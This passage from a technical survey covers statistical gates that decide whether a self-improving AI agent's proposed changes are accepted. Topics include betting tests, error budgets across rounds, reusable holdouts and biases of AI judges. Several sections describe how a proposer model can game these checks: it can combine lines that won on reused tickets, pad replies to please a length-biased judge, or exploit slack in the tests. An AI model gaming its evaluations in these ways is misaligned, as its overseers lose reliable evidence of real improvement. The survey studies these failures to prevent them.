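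Tests of such small differences can be very long. *SPRT questions*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, includes a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games. A chess engine can generate as many new games as a test needs, but the support agent has only 200 tickets.

### Betting on the candidate

Wald's limits control the error rates only approximately, and the test needs a stated alternative. Testing by betting uses similar arithmetic and gives a guarantee that holds exactly. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys this approach. A hypothetical gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of their current wealth on the candidate before each discordant pair. A win multiplies this wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate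 when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

If the change is worthless, each pair is a fair coin toss, and the average multiplier is ½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1. The gambler can expect neither to gain nor to lose. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that in such a game

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose gamblers stop on reaching 20. No stopping plan can make a fair game profitable, so their average final wealth is at most 1. Wealth can't fall below zero, so if more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1. Therefore at most 5% can reach 20. A harmful change makes the bets worse than fair, which lowers the chance further.

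Because of the word "ever", the 5% limit covers every check the company could make. The company can therefore check its wealth after each ticket, stop on reaching 20, or test another hundred tickets because wealth has reached 15. However, the 2023 paper *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* warns that the inequality does not by itself justify changing the later experiment or the test. If the proposer rewords the refund line halfway through, the new wording has to start again with a wealth of 1.

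PACE, the gate by ZayxShawn, uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, as in the example of Wald's test. Seven straight wins bring wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough to pass. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins (ln 2/ln 1.5).

With 18 wins and 8 losses, the refund line ends at 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁸ = 5.8. It passes only if wealth reached 20 at some earlier point, which happens in about 28% of the possible orders of its results. The company should therefore shuffle the tickets before the test and keep to that order. Over 26 discordant pairs, the methods compare as follows:

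| Method | Worthless change passes | Change that wins 70% of pairs passes |
|---|---|---|
| One exact test at the end | 3.8% | 63% |
| Exact test after every pair | 11.7% | 74% |
| Betting with λ = 0.5 | 2.8% | 47% |

The betting test allows testing to continue, but this reduces its power somewhat. A change that wins 70% of its pairs needs an average of about 40 pairs to reach a wealth of 20. At the refund line's rate of disagreement, that takes about 300 tickets.

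### Choosing the size of the bet

A bet of half the gambler's wealth works well for large improvements and badly for small ones. If a share q of n discordant pairs are wins, wealth is 1.5^(qn) × 0.5^((1 − q)n). It stays level when the gains and losses balance on a logarithmic scale:

q ln 1.5 = (1 − q) ln 2, so q = 0.693/(0.405 + 0.693) = 0.63

Wealth tends to shrink when fewer than about 63% of discordant pairs are wins, even though anything above 50% is a real improvement. On the refund line, where 13% of pairs are discordant, this affects true gains of less than about 3.4 points. A change that wins 60% of its discordant pairs gains 2.6 points, yet it would pass less than half the time even with unlimited tickets. Extra tickets never lower its chance of passing, but they add less and less, because after an unlucky start its wealth is likely to keep falling.

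For a known share of wins, the bet that makes wealth grow fastest is λ = 2q − 1, or 20% of wealth when q is 60%. The approximate number of discordant pairs needed to reach 20 depends heavily on the bet:

| True share of wins | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | Wealth shrinks | Wealth shrinks |
| 60% | 200 | 150 | Wealth shrinks |
| 70% | 85 | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 55 | 30 | 16 |

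The developer does not know the share of wins in advance. Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to avoid relying on one guess, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) traces both to Wald's 1947 work.

An adaptive bet uses the results so far to set the next bet. For example, the gate can estimate the share of wins as (wins + 1)/(pairs + 2) and bet a fraction of the gambler's wealth equal to twice that estimate minus 1, or nothing if the result is negative. The first bet is then zero, and the second is a third of the wealth if the first pair was a win. Eight straight wins are still enough to pass. The gate has to choose each bet before it sees the next result, or the game is no longer fair. Without the added 1 and 2 in the estimate, the gate would bet everything after one win, and a loss on that bet would leave it with nothing, however good the later results were. *Universal Log-Optimality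 for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) covers adaptive strategies whose growth rate approaches the best achievable one in the long run.

A mixed bet divides the starting wealth among several fixed bets and adds up the results. Suppose the gate puts half on λ = 0.1 and half on λ = 0.5. Passing on straight wins now takes nine instead of eight. In return, a change that wins 60% of its pairs will eventually pass if there are enough tickets, typically within about 250 discordant pairs. This takes longer than with λ = 0.1 alone, because the half on λ = 0.1 may have to grow forty-fold to bring the total to 20.

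Neither method would have helped much with the refund line. Even the best fixed bet in hindsight, λ = 0.38, would have left wealth at only 7.2 after all 26 pairs. The evidence is strong enough for one planned test but too weak for a test that allows unlimited checking.

### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Another model proposed one change to the agent's prompt in each round. Most runs used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Others used SVAMP (also arithmetic) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The gate used the same 40 selection questions in every round. A separate audit of 120 questions determined which accepted changes were false or harmful, but did not affect decisions.

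The first experiment tested whether the gates would accept the removal of the planted harmful instruction. Averages over five runs on GSM8K were:

| Model | Gate | Changes per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | Fixed paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
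| 3B | Fixed paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE led greedy acceptance by an average of 20 points on the larger model, but the standard deviation between greedy runs was 30 points. ZayxShawn attributes the difference to occasional harmful changes and treats the average gap as within the noise. The more dependable benefit was consistency, since PACE's results varied by only 4 points. On SVAMP, PACE gained 43 points with the 1.5B model and 45 with the 3B model, compared with 41 and 45 for greedy acceptance.

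PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance on the 1.5B model, 1,712 compared with 2,080. Early acceptance can explain only a little of this, because each run accepted only one candidate. A gate can also save evaluations by stopping when a candidate can no longer pass. If wealth is 1 and seven questions remain, even seven wins would raise it only to 17, below the threshold. Stopping there saves 7 of 40 questions, or 17.5%, without changing any decision. The published algorithm doesn't include this step, but it would explain a saving of about this size.

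In the second experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the agent chose its words with some randomness (temperature 0.7), so scores varied between runs. Averages over three runs on GSM8K were:

| Model | Greedy: changes per run | Greedy: false | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: changes per run | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 | 0 |
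| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy acceptance kept changing the prompt without improving it, and made the smallest model, at 1.5B, worse, though that drop is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On SVAMP and ARC-Challenge, greedy acceptance made 12 to 16 changes per run, 67 to 93% of them false, while PACE made none. On GSM8K, PACE accepted one change across three runs on each of the two smaller models. Both changes were apparently false, since the reported false rate of 33% makes sense only as an average over the three runs.

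These experiments are good evidence against greedy acceptance but weaker evidence for betting, because the fixed paired test did as well as PACE in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. The first experiment tested only whether a gate can detect a very large gain. In the second, hardly any changes were worth accepting, so a gate that rejected everything would also have looked excellent.

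PACE's settings would make smaller gains hard to detect with 40 questions. Wealth cannot reach 20 until wins exceed losses by at least eight, a gain of 20 percentage points on this selection set. The exact McNemar test needs a lead of only five. ZayxShawn varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the selection set from 20 to 80 questions, and PACE found the planted improvement every time without a false commit. But that improvement was 57 percentage points, large enough to detect even with stricter settings, so this result is weak evidence of how PACE would handle ordinary edits.

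The milder harmful instruction, worth 18 points when removed, gave a better idea of how much improvement the gate misses. On the 1.5B model, PACE gained 14 of those points on average, or 78%, with no false commits. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of its changes were harmful. A run usually either removes the instruction or keeps it, so PACE probably missed the improvement entirely in some runs. ZayxShawn advises against the gate when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change. In that case, a higher α or a larger selection set would help.

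The experiments test only prompt edits, using one proposer and one family of small models, with three to five runs per setting. ZayxShawn argues that the gate should work equally well for skills or code because it needs only paired results, but has not tested this.

The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that it covers a single round and not the whole process. Their own gate, TRUST, adapts the bet within a round and divides an error budget among the rounds.

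Hu and Tang note that even the guarantee for one candidate no longer holds if the system picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same questions from round to round. Suppose the proposer writes sixteen worthless rewrites of the refund line, and their results are independent. The chance that at least one would pass PACE's test within 26 discordant pairs is about 36%, and choosing the highest scorer on those same tickets tends to select one that would pass. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof does not cover reuse across rounds, and relies on the experiments for that case. Using fresh tickets for the final test, like the confirmation data that Wu and colleagues set aside, restores the guarantee for the chosen candidate.

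## Controlling errors over many changes

If the proposer offers 100 worthless changes and the gate tests each at the 5% level, five will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A stricter level for each test solves this problem, but it does not correct the bias that arises when the system tests every candidate on the same examples. Later candidates begin to fit the quirks of those examples, so their results look better than they should.

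### How a reused selection set misleads

This fitting can happen even if the proposer never reads the selection tickets. Suppose each line it writes fixes or breaks one of the 200 tickets at random and makes no difference on average to future tickets. Greedy acceptance keeps the lines that fix a ticket and rejects those that break one. After twenty accepted lines, the rulebook resolves 140 of the 200 tickets, or 70%, but still only 60% of new ones.

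A gate that uses McNemar's test would reject each of these lines, because one win is not enough. But if the proposer can see the scores in the log, it can combine five lines that each gained a ticket into one candidate. That candidate has five wins and no losses, so p = 0.031 and it passes. With twenty such lines, p is about one in a million, so a much stricter significance level would not stop it either. The test assumes that nobody used these tickets' outcomes to write the candidate, but the proposer used them to choose the lines.

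The simplest remedy is to use fresh tickets for each test. Two methods from 2015 instead reuse one set of examples for many tests by limiting how much each result reveals.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a mechanism for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The leaderboard reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the previous best by at least that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A step of 5 points would hide the one-ticket gains above, so the proposer could not tell which lines to combine. The support agent's reported score could rise at most eight times between 60% and 100%. Over 100 attempts, there would be about 350 billion possible sequences of reports, compared with about 10²³⁰ if the system reported exact scores. The number of tickets needed to keep every reported score accurate grows with the logarithm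 of this count, so the step reduces the number of tickets about twentyfold. The Ladder still needs many tickets, because halving its worst-case error takes about eight times as many.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that compares the score on the training data with the score on held-out data. If the two are close, the method returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The noise hides the influence of any single example. A proposer can therefore request a great many scores, as long as few of the requests expose overfitting. Both methods keep reported scores accurate, but neither limits how many worthless changes a system adopts.

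### Two ways to count errors over a run

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false commit in the whole run. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted changes that are false commits, where the share counts as zero if the gate accepts nothing.

Testing each candidate at 5% controls neither. If 20 of 100 candidates are real improvements and the gate has 80% power, it accepts 16 good changes and about 4 worthless ones, so roughly a fifth of the accepted changes are worthless. If only 5 candidates are real improvements, it accepts 4 good changes and almost 5 worthless ones, so more than half are worthless. This share rises as fewer candidates are real improvements, even if the gate stays the same.

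The familywise rate is the right target when a single bad change, such as an edit to the support agent's identity checks, could do serious or lasting damage. The false discovery rate suits a long run of small, reversible edits, where a few useless lines are acceptable alongside many good ones. It counts a disastrous edit the same as a useless one. It is also no more lenient than the familywise rate when every candidate is worthless, because any acceptance then makes the false share 100% and the two rates are equal.

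### Dividing a fixed error budget

*PALO* (Greiner, 1996) combines hill climbing with a limit δ on the total probability of error. It compares the current version with every version that one change could produce, adding examples until one of the changed versions is reliably better. It then moves to that version and starts again. The *i*-th comparison is allowed an error probability of 6δ/(π²i²), so the total never exceeds δ, however many comparisons PALO makes. PALO stops when there is strong enough evidence that no single change would gain more than a chosen amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, every move was an improvement and no single change to the final version would gain more than that amount.

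PALO uses up part of its error budget on every candidate each time it checks the results, which makes it very cautious. With ten candidate lines and a check after each of 200 tickets, it makes 2,000 comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a line then needs a measured gain of 43 points to pass, compared with 17 points in a single planned test. This helps explain why PALO adopted nothing within 100 problems when Gratch and DeJong tested it.

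The Statistical Gödel Machine charges the budget once for each complete test. In the revised version, Wu and colleagues give the *k*-th confirmation attempt the level

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. A candidate that fails on the selection data uses none of δ, but one that reaches the confirmation data uses up its share whatever the result.

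The proof that this limits the familywise error rate is short. Before attempt *k*, the system freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the test, so that a candidate with no real advantage passes with probability at most α_k, whatever happened earlier. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum is

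δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …]

Everything after the first 1 cancels, so the total never exceeds δ. The tests do not have to be independent, and the number of attempts can be unlimited. If the score and the kind of tickets stay the same, and the system installs exactly what it tested, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change improves the rulebook.

The proof depends on fresh evidence, because the limit of α_k has to hold given everything the proposer has already learned. Wu and colleagues show that new random draws from a fixed pool are enough, even if some examples repeat, as long as the system freezes the candidate before drawing. But the guarantee then applies only to the average score on that pool, so a proposer that gradually learns the pool can raise that score without improving on new cases.

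Each attempt needs stronger evidence than the one before:

| Attempt | Level | Wealth needed in a betting test | Straight wins needed with λ = 0.5 | Straight wins needed in McNemar's test | Tickets for 80% power with a change like the refund line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 | 6 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 | 7 | 530 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 | 12 | 880 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 | 18 | 1,410 |

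The refund line won 18 of its 26 discordant pairs, so it would fail even as the first attempt. It would need 19 wins to pass on the first attempt and 22 on the tenth. The required number of tickets rises fairly slowly, though, so a company that can keep collecting tickets can keep testing.

Other schedules distribute the same 5% differently. The first version of the Statistical Gödel Machine used a harmonic schedule, in which the share is proportional to 1/k and the developer fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1/[k log²(k + 1)], which need no maximum. These shares must be scaled to keep their total within 5%, and merely halving the expression would make them add up to 1.69 times that limit.

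| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, at most 100 attempts | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Harmonic, at most 100 attempts | 0.96% | 0.096% | 0.0096% |
| Wu and colleagues, revised | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.0005% |
| Sengupta | 3.1% | 0.026% | 0.0007% |

A schedule that gives early tests a larger share of the error budget suits a proposer whose best ideas come first. Equal shares make more sense for a company that plans 100 tests and expects good ideas throughout.

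If the amount of evidence per attempt stays fixed, the error budget eventually becomes too small for any change to pass. Suppose every test yields 26 discordant pairs. The best possible result, 26 wins and no losses, has p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and from attempt 1,832 onward the significance level is below that. With one attempt a night, the gate would stop accepting anything after about five years, and it would miss most real improvements long before then. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of evidence from one attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite, however long the run. Larger tests can avoid this. Resetting the budget also restores the gate's power, but it gives up the guarantee for the whole run.

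### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues simulated runs of 40 proposals, of which some were beneficial, some worthless and some harmful. They compared the shared budget with a gate that tested every candidate at 5%. Both gates used four observations to screen each candidate and then a betting test with up to 512 more. The largest available improvement was either 0.25 or 0.10 on an arbitrary scale. Results over 2,000 runs were:

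| Largest improvement | Gate | Runs with a false commit | Improvements accepted per run | Total gain | Observations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6,737 |

The shared budget prevented most false commits but led to a worse final result. The final result was also worse in two further settings where good changes made later ones more likely. Nearly all the false commits it prevented were changes with no effect. Even the 5% gate made a harmful commit in at most one run out of 2,000.

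The 5% gate did well partly because its test was stricter than 5%. It checked the wealth only after 32, 128 and 512 observations, and with those checks a worthless candidate passes about 1% of the time. About 12 of the 40 proposals had no effect, and the screen removed roughly two-thirds of them, leaving about four to test. Four tests at 1% give close to the 4% in the table. A gate that used its full 5% on every test would have made more errors, so the budget would have had more errors to prevent.

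Later tests have less power. In a separate calculation, the betting test has 28.7% power at the 5% level and 4.6% at the tenth attempt's level for a candidate that wins 55% of its pairs. A better test could recover only part of this loss, because with 512 observations no valid test can have more than 14.6% power at the tenth attempt's level.

In a second simulation, the proposer adjusted the number of steps in a numerical integration method, and a result counted as correct if its error was at most 0.001. Accepting candidates on the screening score alone led to a harmful commit in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget produced no false commits in 2,000 runs and raised final accuracy from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at 5% also produced no false commits and used slightly fewer evaluations. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made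 no errors either, so the confirmation tests added evaluations without preventing any errors.

Wu and colleagues also used the shared budget in their image-classifier run on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs. The first candidate had to pass at 2.5% and did, with p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴²⁷. The second had to pass at 0.83%, but it had more losses than wins, so it would have failed even at 5%. The run shows that a system can accept a change, build on it and reject the next one. It doesn't show that the shared budget improved any decision, and two attempts are far too few to measure an error rate.

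Wu and colleagues included a control that continued training at the old learning rate. It reached 68.8% on the audit data, up from 65.4%, while the accepted candidate reached 77.4%, so most of the gain came from the new learning rate. Confirmation took only about 32 seconds per attempt after four hours of training. For an agent that needs minutes per task, the confirmation runs would take up a much larger share of the total time.

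### What changed between the two versions

The first version, by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, made stronger claims about machine learning experiments. The revision no longer counts several of them as certified improvements:

| Experiment | First reported as | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | Certified gain of 5.5 points | The 5.5 points came from a different baseline. The 30 matched pairs show a gain of 1.5 points |
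| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | Certified gain of about 2.4 points | The lower bounds are below zero |
| LunarLander (a simulated landing task) | Accepted improvement | The lower bounds stay below zero with up to 19 pairs |
| ImageNet-100, 40 proposals | Changes adopted in rounds 6 and 21 | Exploratory. A recheck of round 21 under stated assumptions gives a lower bound below zero |

These changes may still have been improvements, but the evidence did not meet the paper's own standard. The new ImageNet-100 run replaced them as the demonstration.

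The revision also drops the claim that drawing on the budget only when a candidate reaches confirmation is more powerful than drawing on it every round. In the first version's test, the experimenters added 4 points to each candidate's confirmed accuracy, and a change was accepted only under the confirmation-only schedule. But different rounds had reached confirmation under the two schedules, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the schedule. The revised paper describes the confirmation-only schedule as one option with no general advantage.

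The first version's betting test had a more serious flaw, because it carried wealth over from one candidate to the next. If a good candidate raised the wealth to 25, the next one started at 25, above the threshold of 20, and could pass without any evidence of its own. The test also bet its entire wealth each time, so with right-or-wrong scores a single loss would reduce the wealth to zero for the rest of the run. In the revised simulations, the test starts each candidate with a wealth of 1 and bets a fifth of it. Anyone who implements the method should use the revised version.

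### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, controls a version of the false discovery rate. An accepted change counts as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerated loss ε. In the main experiments, ε was 10 points, the target for the share of bad changes was 30%, and each run had 30 rounds.

In each round, the proposer writes a candidate. A language model reads the candidate and the run's history, then recommends whether to spend an equal share of the remaining budget, or more or less than that. Suppose it recommends the equal share, which is 30%/30 = 1%. The gate multiplies this by one more than the number of changes it has accepted so far to get the test's significance level. The first test therefore uses a level of 1% and needs a wealth of 100. Acceptances add nothing to the budget, but after four of them the same 1% of budget gives a level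 of 5%, which needs a wealth of only 20.

This is valid because the share is measured against all changes accepted by the end of the run. If the gate has already accepted four changes and then accepts a bad one, that change makes up at most a fifth of the final total. A test at 5% therefore adds at most 1 percentage point to the expected share of bad changes, which is the amount the gate deducted. The deductions cannot total more than 30%. The language model can waste the budget by favouring poor candidates, but it cannot break the guarantee, because the gate fixes each test's level before the results are available. In one ablation, the model's advice raised the final score from 43.8% to 44.9%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

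The gate then draws examples at random from a fixed pool, without repeats within the round, and updates the wealth after each one. Let Y be 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. With a bet η, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + η(Y − u)/u, where u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

Here ζ is the chance that the next example drawn is one that an earlier round has already used, and β is an allowance for the advantage that reuse gives. If ε and β are both zero, u is ½ and the formula is the same as in PACE. With a bet of half the wealth and the β of 0.01 from the main experiments, the multipliers are:

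| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerated loss | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tolerated loss of 10 points, new example | 1.61 | 1.056 | 0.5 |
| Tolerated loss of 10 points, reused example | 1.59 | 1.043 | 0.5 |

A tie now counts slightly in the candidate's favour, since it is evidence against a loss of 10 points. A candidate that changes nothing would reach a wealth of 100 after 86 ties on new examples, or 109 on reused ones. This follows from the tolerance, but changes that do nothing then count as acceptances, so a series of them would loosen the tests for later candidates.

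The guarantee assumes that, on examples the system has used before, a candidate bad enough to reject never looks better than the formula allows, at any draw and after any history. With β = 0.01, the allowance is 2 points of score. Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate β from data. Two points may be too little, since the selection scores in some of Hu and Tang's greedy runs were off by more than that, even with 256 examples. But those were whole runs of a different gate, so the comparison is rough.

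On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correction reduced the share of accepted changes that failed to improve the score from 23% at β = 0 (no correction) to zero at β = 0.03. The final gain was highest at β = 0.01, but at 11.6 points it was barely above the 11.0 points without correction.

The formal guarantee is weak at these settings. It allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the score by 10 points or more each, and it does not limit smaller losses. In a comparison of five gates, TRUST did far better than the guarantee requires, so the guarantee explains only part of its performance.

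### Small losses that add up

Losses small enough to tolerate once can add up over many changes. Suppose the support agent's gate accepts any change that is no more than 2 points worse than the incumbent, and ten accepted changes each lose 1.5 points. The success rate falls from 60% to 45%, even though every decision was correct by the gate's own standard.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be approved because it is not much worse than an existing one, and the next drug is then compared only with the new one. After several generations, an approved drug may be hardly better than a placebo. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies the same process in software that its makers keep updating. In the paper's simulations, accuracy often declined under simple approval policies that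 did not control error rates. Policies that controlled the number or share of bad approvals limited the decline and still approved most useful updates.

Their policies also compare a new version with earlier approved versions, as He and Liu's streaming system did for each network, so that small losses cannot add up. This part would be the easiest for a company to copy.

A periodic comparison with an old rulebook also catches losses too small to detect one at a time. If two rulebooks disagree on 13% of tickets, detecting a 1.5-point difference takes about 3,600 tickets. Detecting an accumulated loss of 15 points takes fewer than 100 tickets, even if the first and last rulebooks disagree on 30%.

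Gao and colleagues bound how far a run's true score can fall by adding up the tolerated losses of all accepted changes. With a tolerance of 10 points, this bound is useless after ten acceptances. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a strict improvement each time, which is one reason their gate accepts so few changes.

### What the theory proves and leaves open

Sengupta's system, SEA, extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to changes that affect which tasks the agent will meet, a case the original proof excludes. For instance, a better refund rule might lead more customers to ask for refunds. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain that stays valid even if the results are checked continuously. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two sets of scores. For right-or-wrong scores, that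 distance is the difference in success rates, so the penalty removes a fixed fraction of the measured gain.

The lower bound and the budget schedule each have a proof, but Sengupta states that their combination does not. The combination requires a known limit on how strongly changes affect future tasks, and the proposer may learn to exploit whatever slack the tests leave. There is also no experimental evidence about this gate. SEA solved four or five more of 52 programming problems than a control with two strong models, but Sengupta left the gate out of those runs because it took too long.

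In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a self-modifying system can still learn reliably from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the versions it could reach. Capacity measures how many different patterns of answers a system could be made to fit. Without a limit, a series of changes that each look beneficial can produce a system that memorises its examples. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

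The natural cap for a rulebook is its length, but the theorem is then of little practical help. With 100,000 possibilities for each token, a 2,000-token rulebook has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A standard bound that covers all of them at once would need about 4.6 million tickets to guarantee every score to within 5 points, whereas testing one frozen candidate needs only a few hundred fresh tickets. The theorem also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, a separate validation set, and only one kind of modification at a time, unless the analysis covers the combined effect of several kinds.

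*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the total improvement from a series of accepted changes. Its rule accepts a candidate if the gain on tasks that the current agent fails outweighs the largest change the rule allows on tasks that the agent already solves, with a margin for measurement error. Each accepted change then has a minimum gain. If the error allowances for all the steps add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total improvement is no smaller than the sum of those minimums. The proof requires new reference data after each accepted change and a mix of tasks that stays the same.

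The refund line shows how the rule works if we ignore measurement error. Its 18 wins add 9 points to the overall score. The old rulebook resolved 60% of all tickets. If the company allows outcomes to change on up to 10% of those, the rule deducts 6 points and guarantees a gain of at least 3. A second rule that Cai and colleagues propose deducts the actual losses, which were only 4 points, and so gives a gain of 5.

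The difference matters more as the agent improves. An agent that already solves 95% of tickets can gain at most 5 points, but the first rule would still deduct 9.5, so the rule could never accept another change. The second rule removes this ceiling, but testing still takes more runs as the remaining improvements get smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the gap that is left. Their result describes only how the number grows, and the formula requires just two runs for an agent with a 20% failure rate and an average score 1 point below the maximum.

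They also tested the approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with 48 validation tasks for each of four groups. The system generated 288 candidates, and the gate accepted only two. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target, depending on the generation method. Some of those the gate rejected probably looked good by luck, since the audit was noisy too. Further runs confirmed at least one missed improvement, with a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. In the original validation, that candidate's estimated gain on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but its lower bound was 3.8, below the 5 that the gate required.

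None of these guarantees ensures that a system keeps improving. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first accepted change is a real improvement, but the resulting agent cannot generate another change that qualifies.

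## Spot checks against human judgement and known answers

The tests and budgets described so far do not check the evaluator's scores, so a valid test can still approve a worthless rule if the evaluator is biased.

Suppose an AI judge marks the support agent's replies and tends to pass long ones even when they are wrong. The proposer adds the line "Explain every step in full", which makes the replies longer but no more accurate, and the judge's pass rate rises by 6 points. If the per-ticket difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.4, this rise gives p ≈ 0.02 on 200 tickets and p ≈ 0.000001 on 1,000. The second result would pass under Wu and colleagues' shrinking error budget even on the hundredth attempt. Testing on more tickets therefore makes the gate more likely to accept a change that doesn't improve accuracy.

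### What AI judges get wrong

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined LLM judges' preference for long answers as verbosity bias, and newer measurements of it differ a lot from judge to judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and recorded which version each judge preferred. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, both in favour of the padded version. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12.

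The same judge can behave differently on another task. GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices 419 times in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers questions that need long answers. In 248 of those cases, it picked a long answer where people preferred a concise one.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found hardly any verbosity bias in 21 judges from nine providers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded about 0.01. But the study used answers as models had written them, without padding. A proposer rewarded for favourable verdicts can make replies much longer than usual, so the test with padded answers is closer to the conditions a gate operates in.

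Norman and colleagues found larger effects from the order of the answers. They showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. This position bias ranged from 0.2 to 19 percentage points. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always repeated their verdicts when asked again, yet had position biases above 10 points. Swapping the order therefore reveals an error that rerunning the judge doesn't.

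A judge's prompt can also bias it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge's prompt included a few worked examples, and the judge then marked answers as acceptable or not. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same. An equal skew towards rejections had little effect.

Subtracting a known bias, for instance by penalising length, can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an example from a collection of machine-written summaries. Human ratings rose with length, with a correlation of 0.79, and removing the judge's length preference made it worse at finding the best summaries. A developer would still need human scores to know how much of the preference is justified.

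### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Norman and colleagues found agreement of 79 to 85% on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with human verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.38 to 0.51. It is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

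Chance probably explains only part of the gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, but the kappa figures seem to include them.

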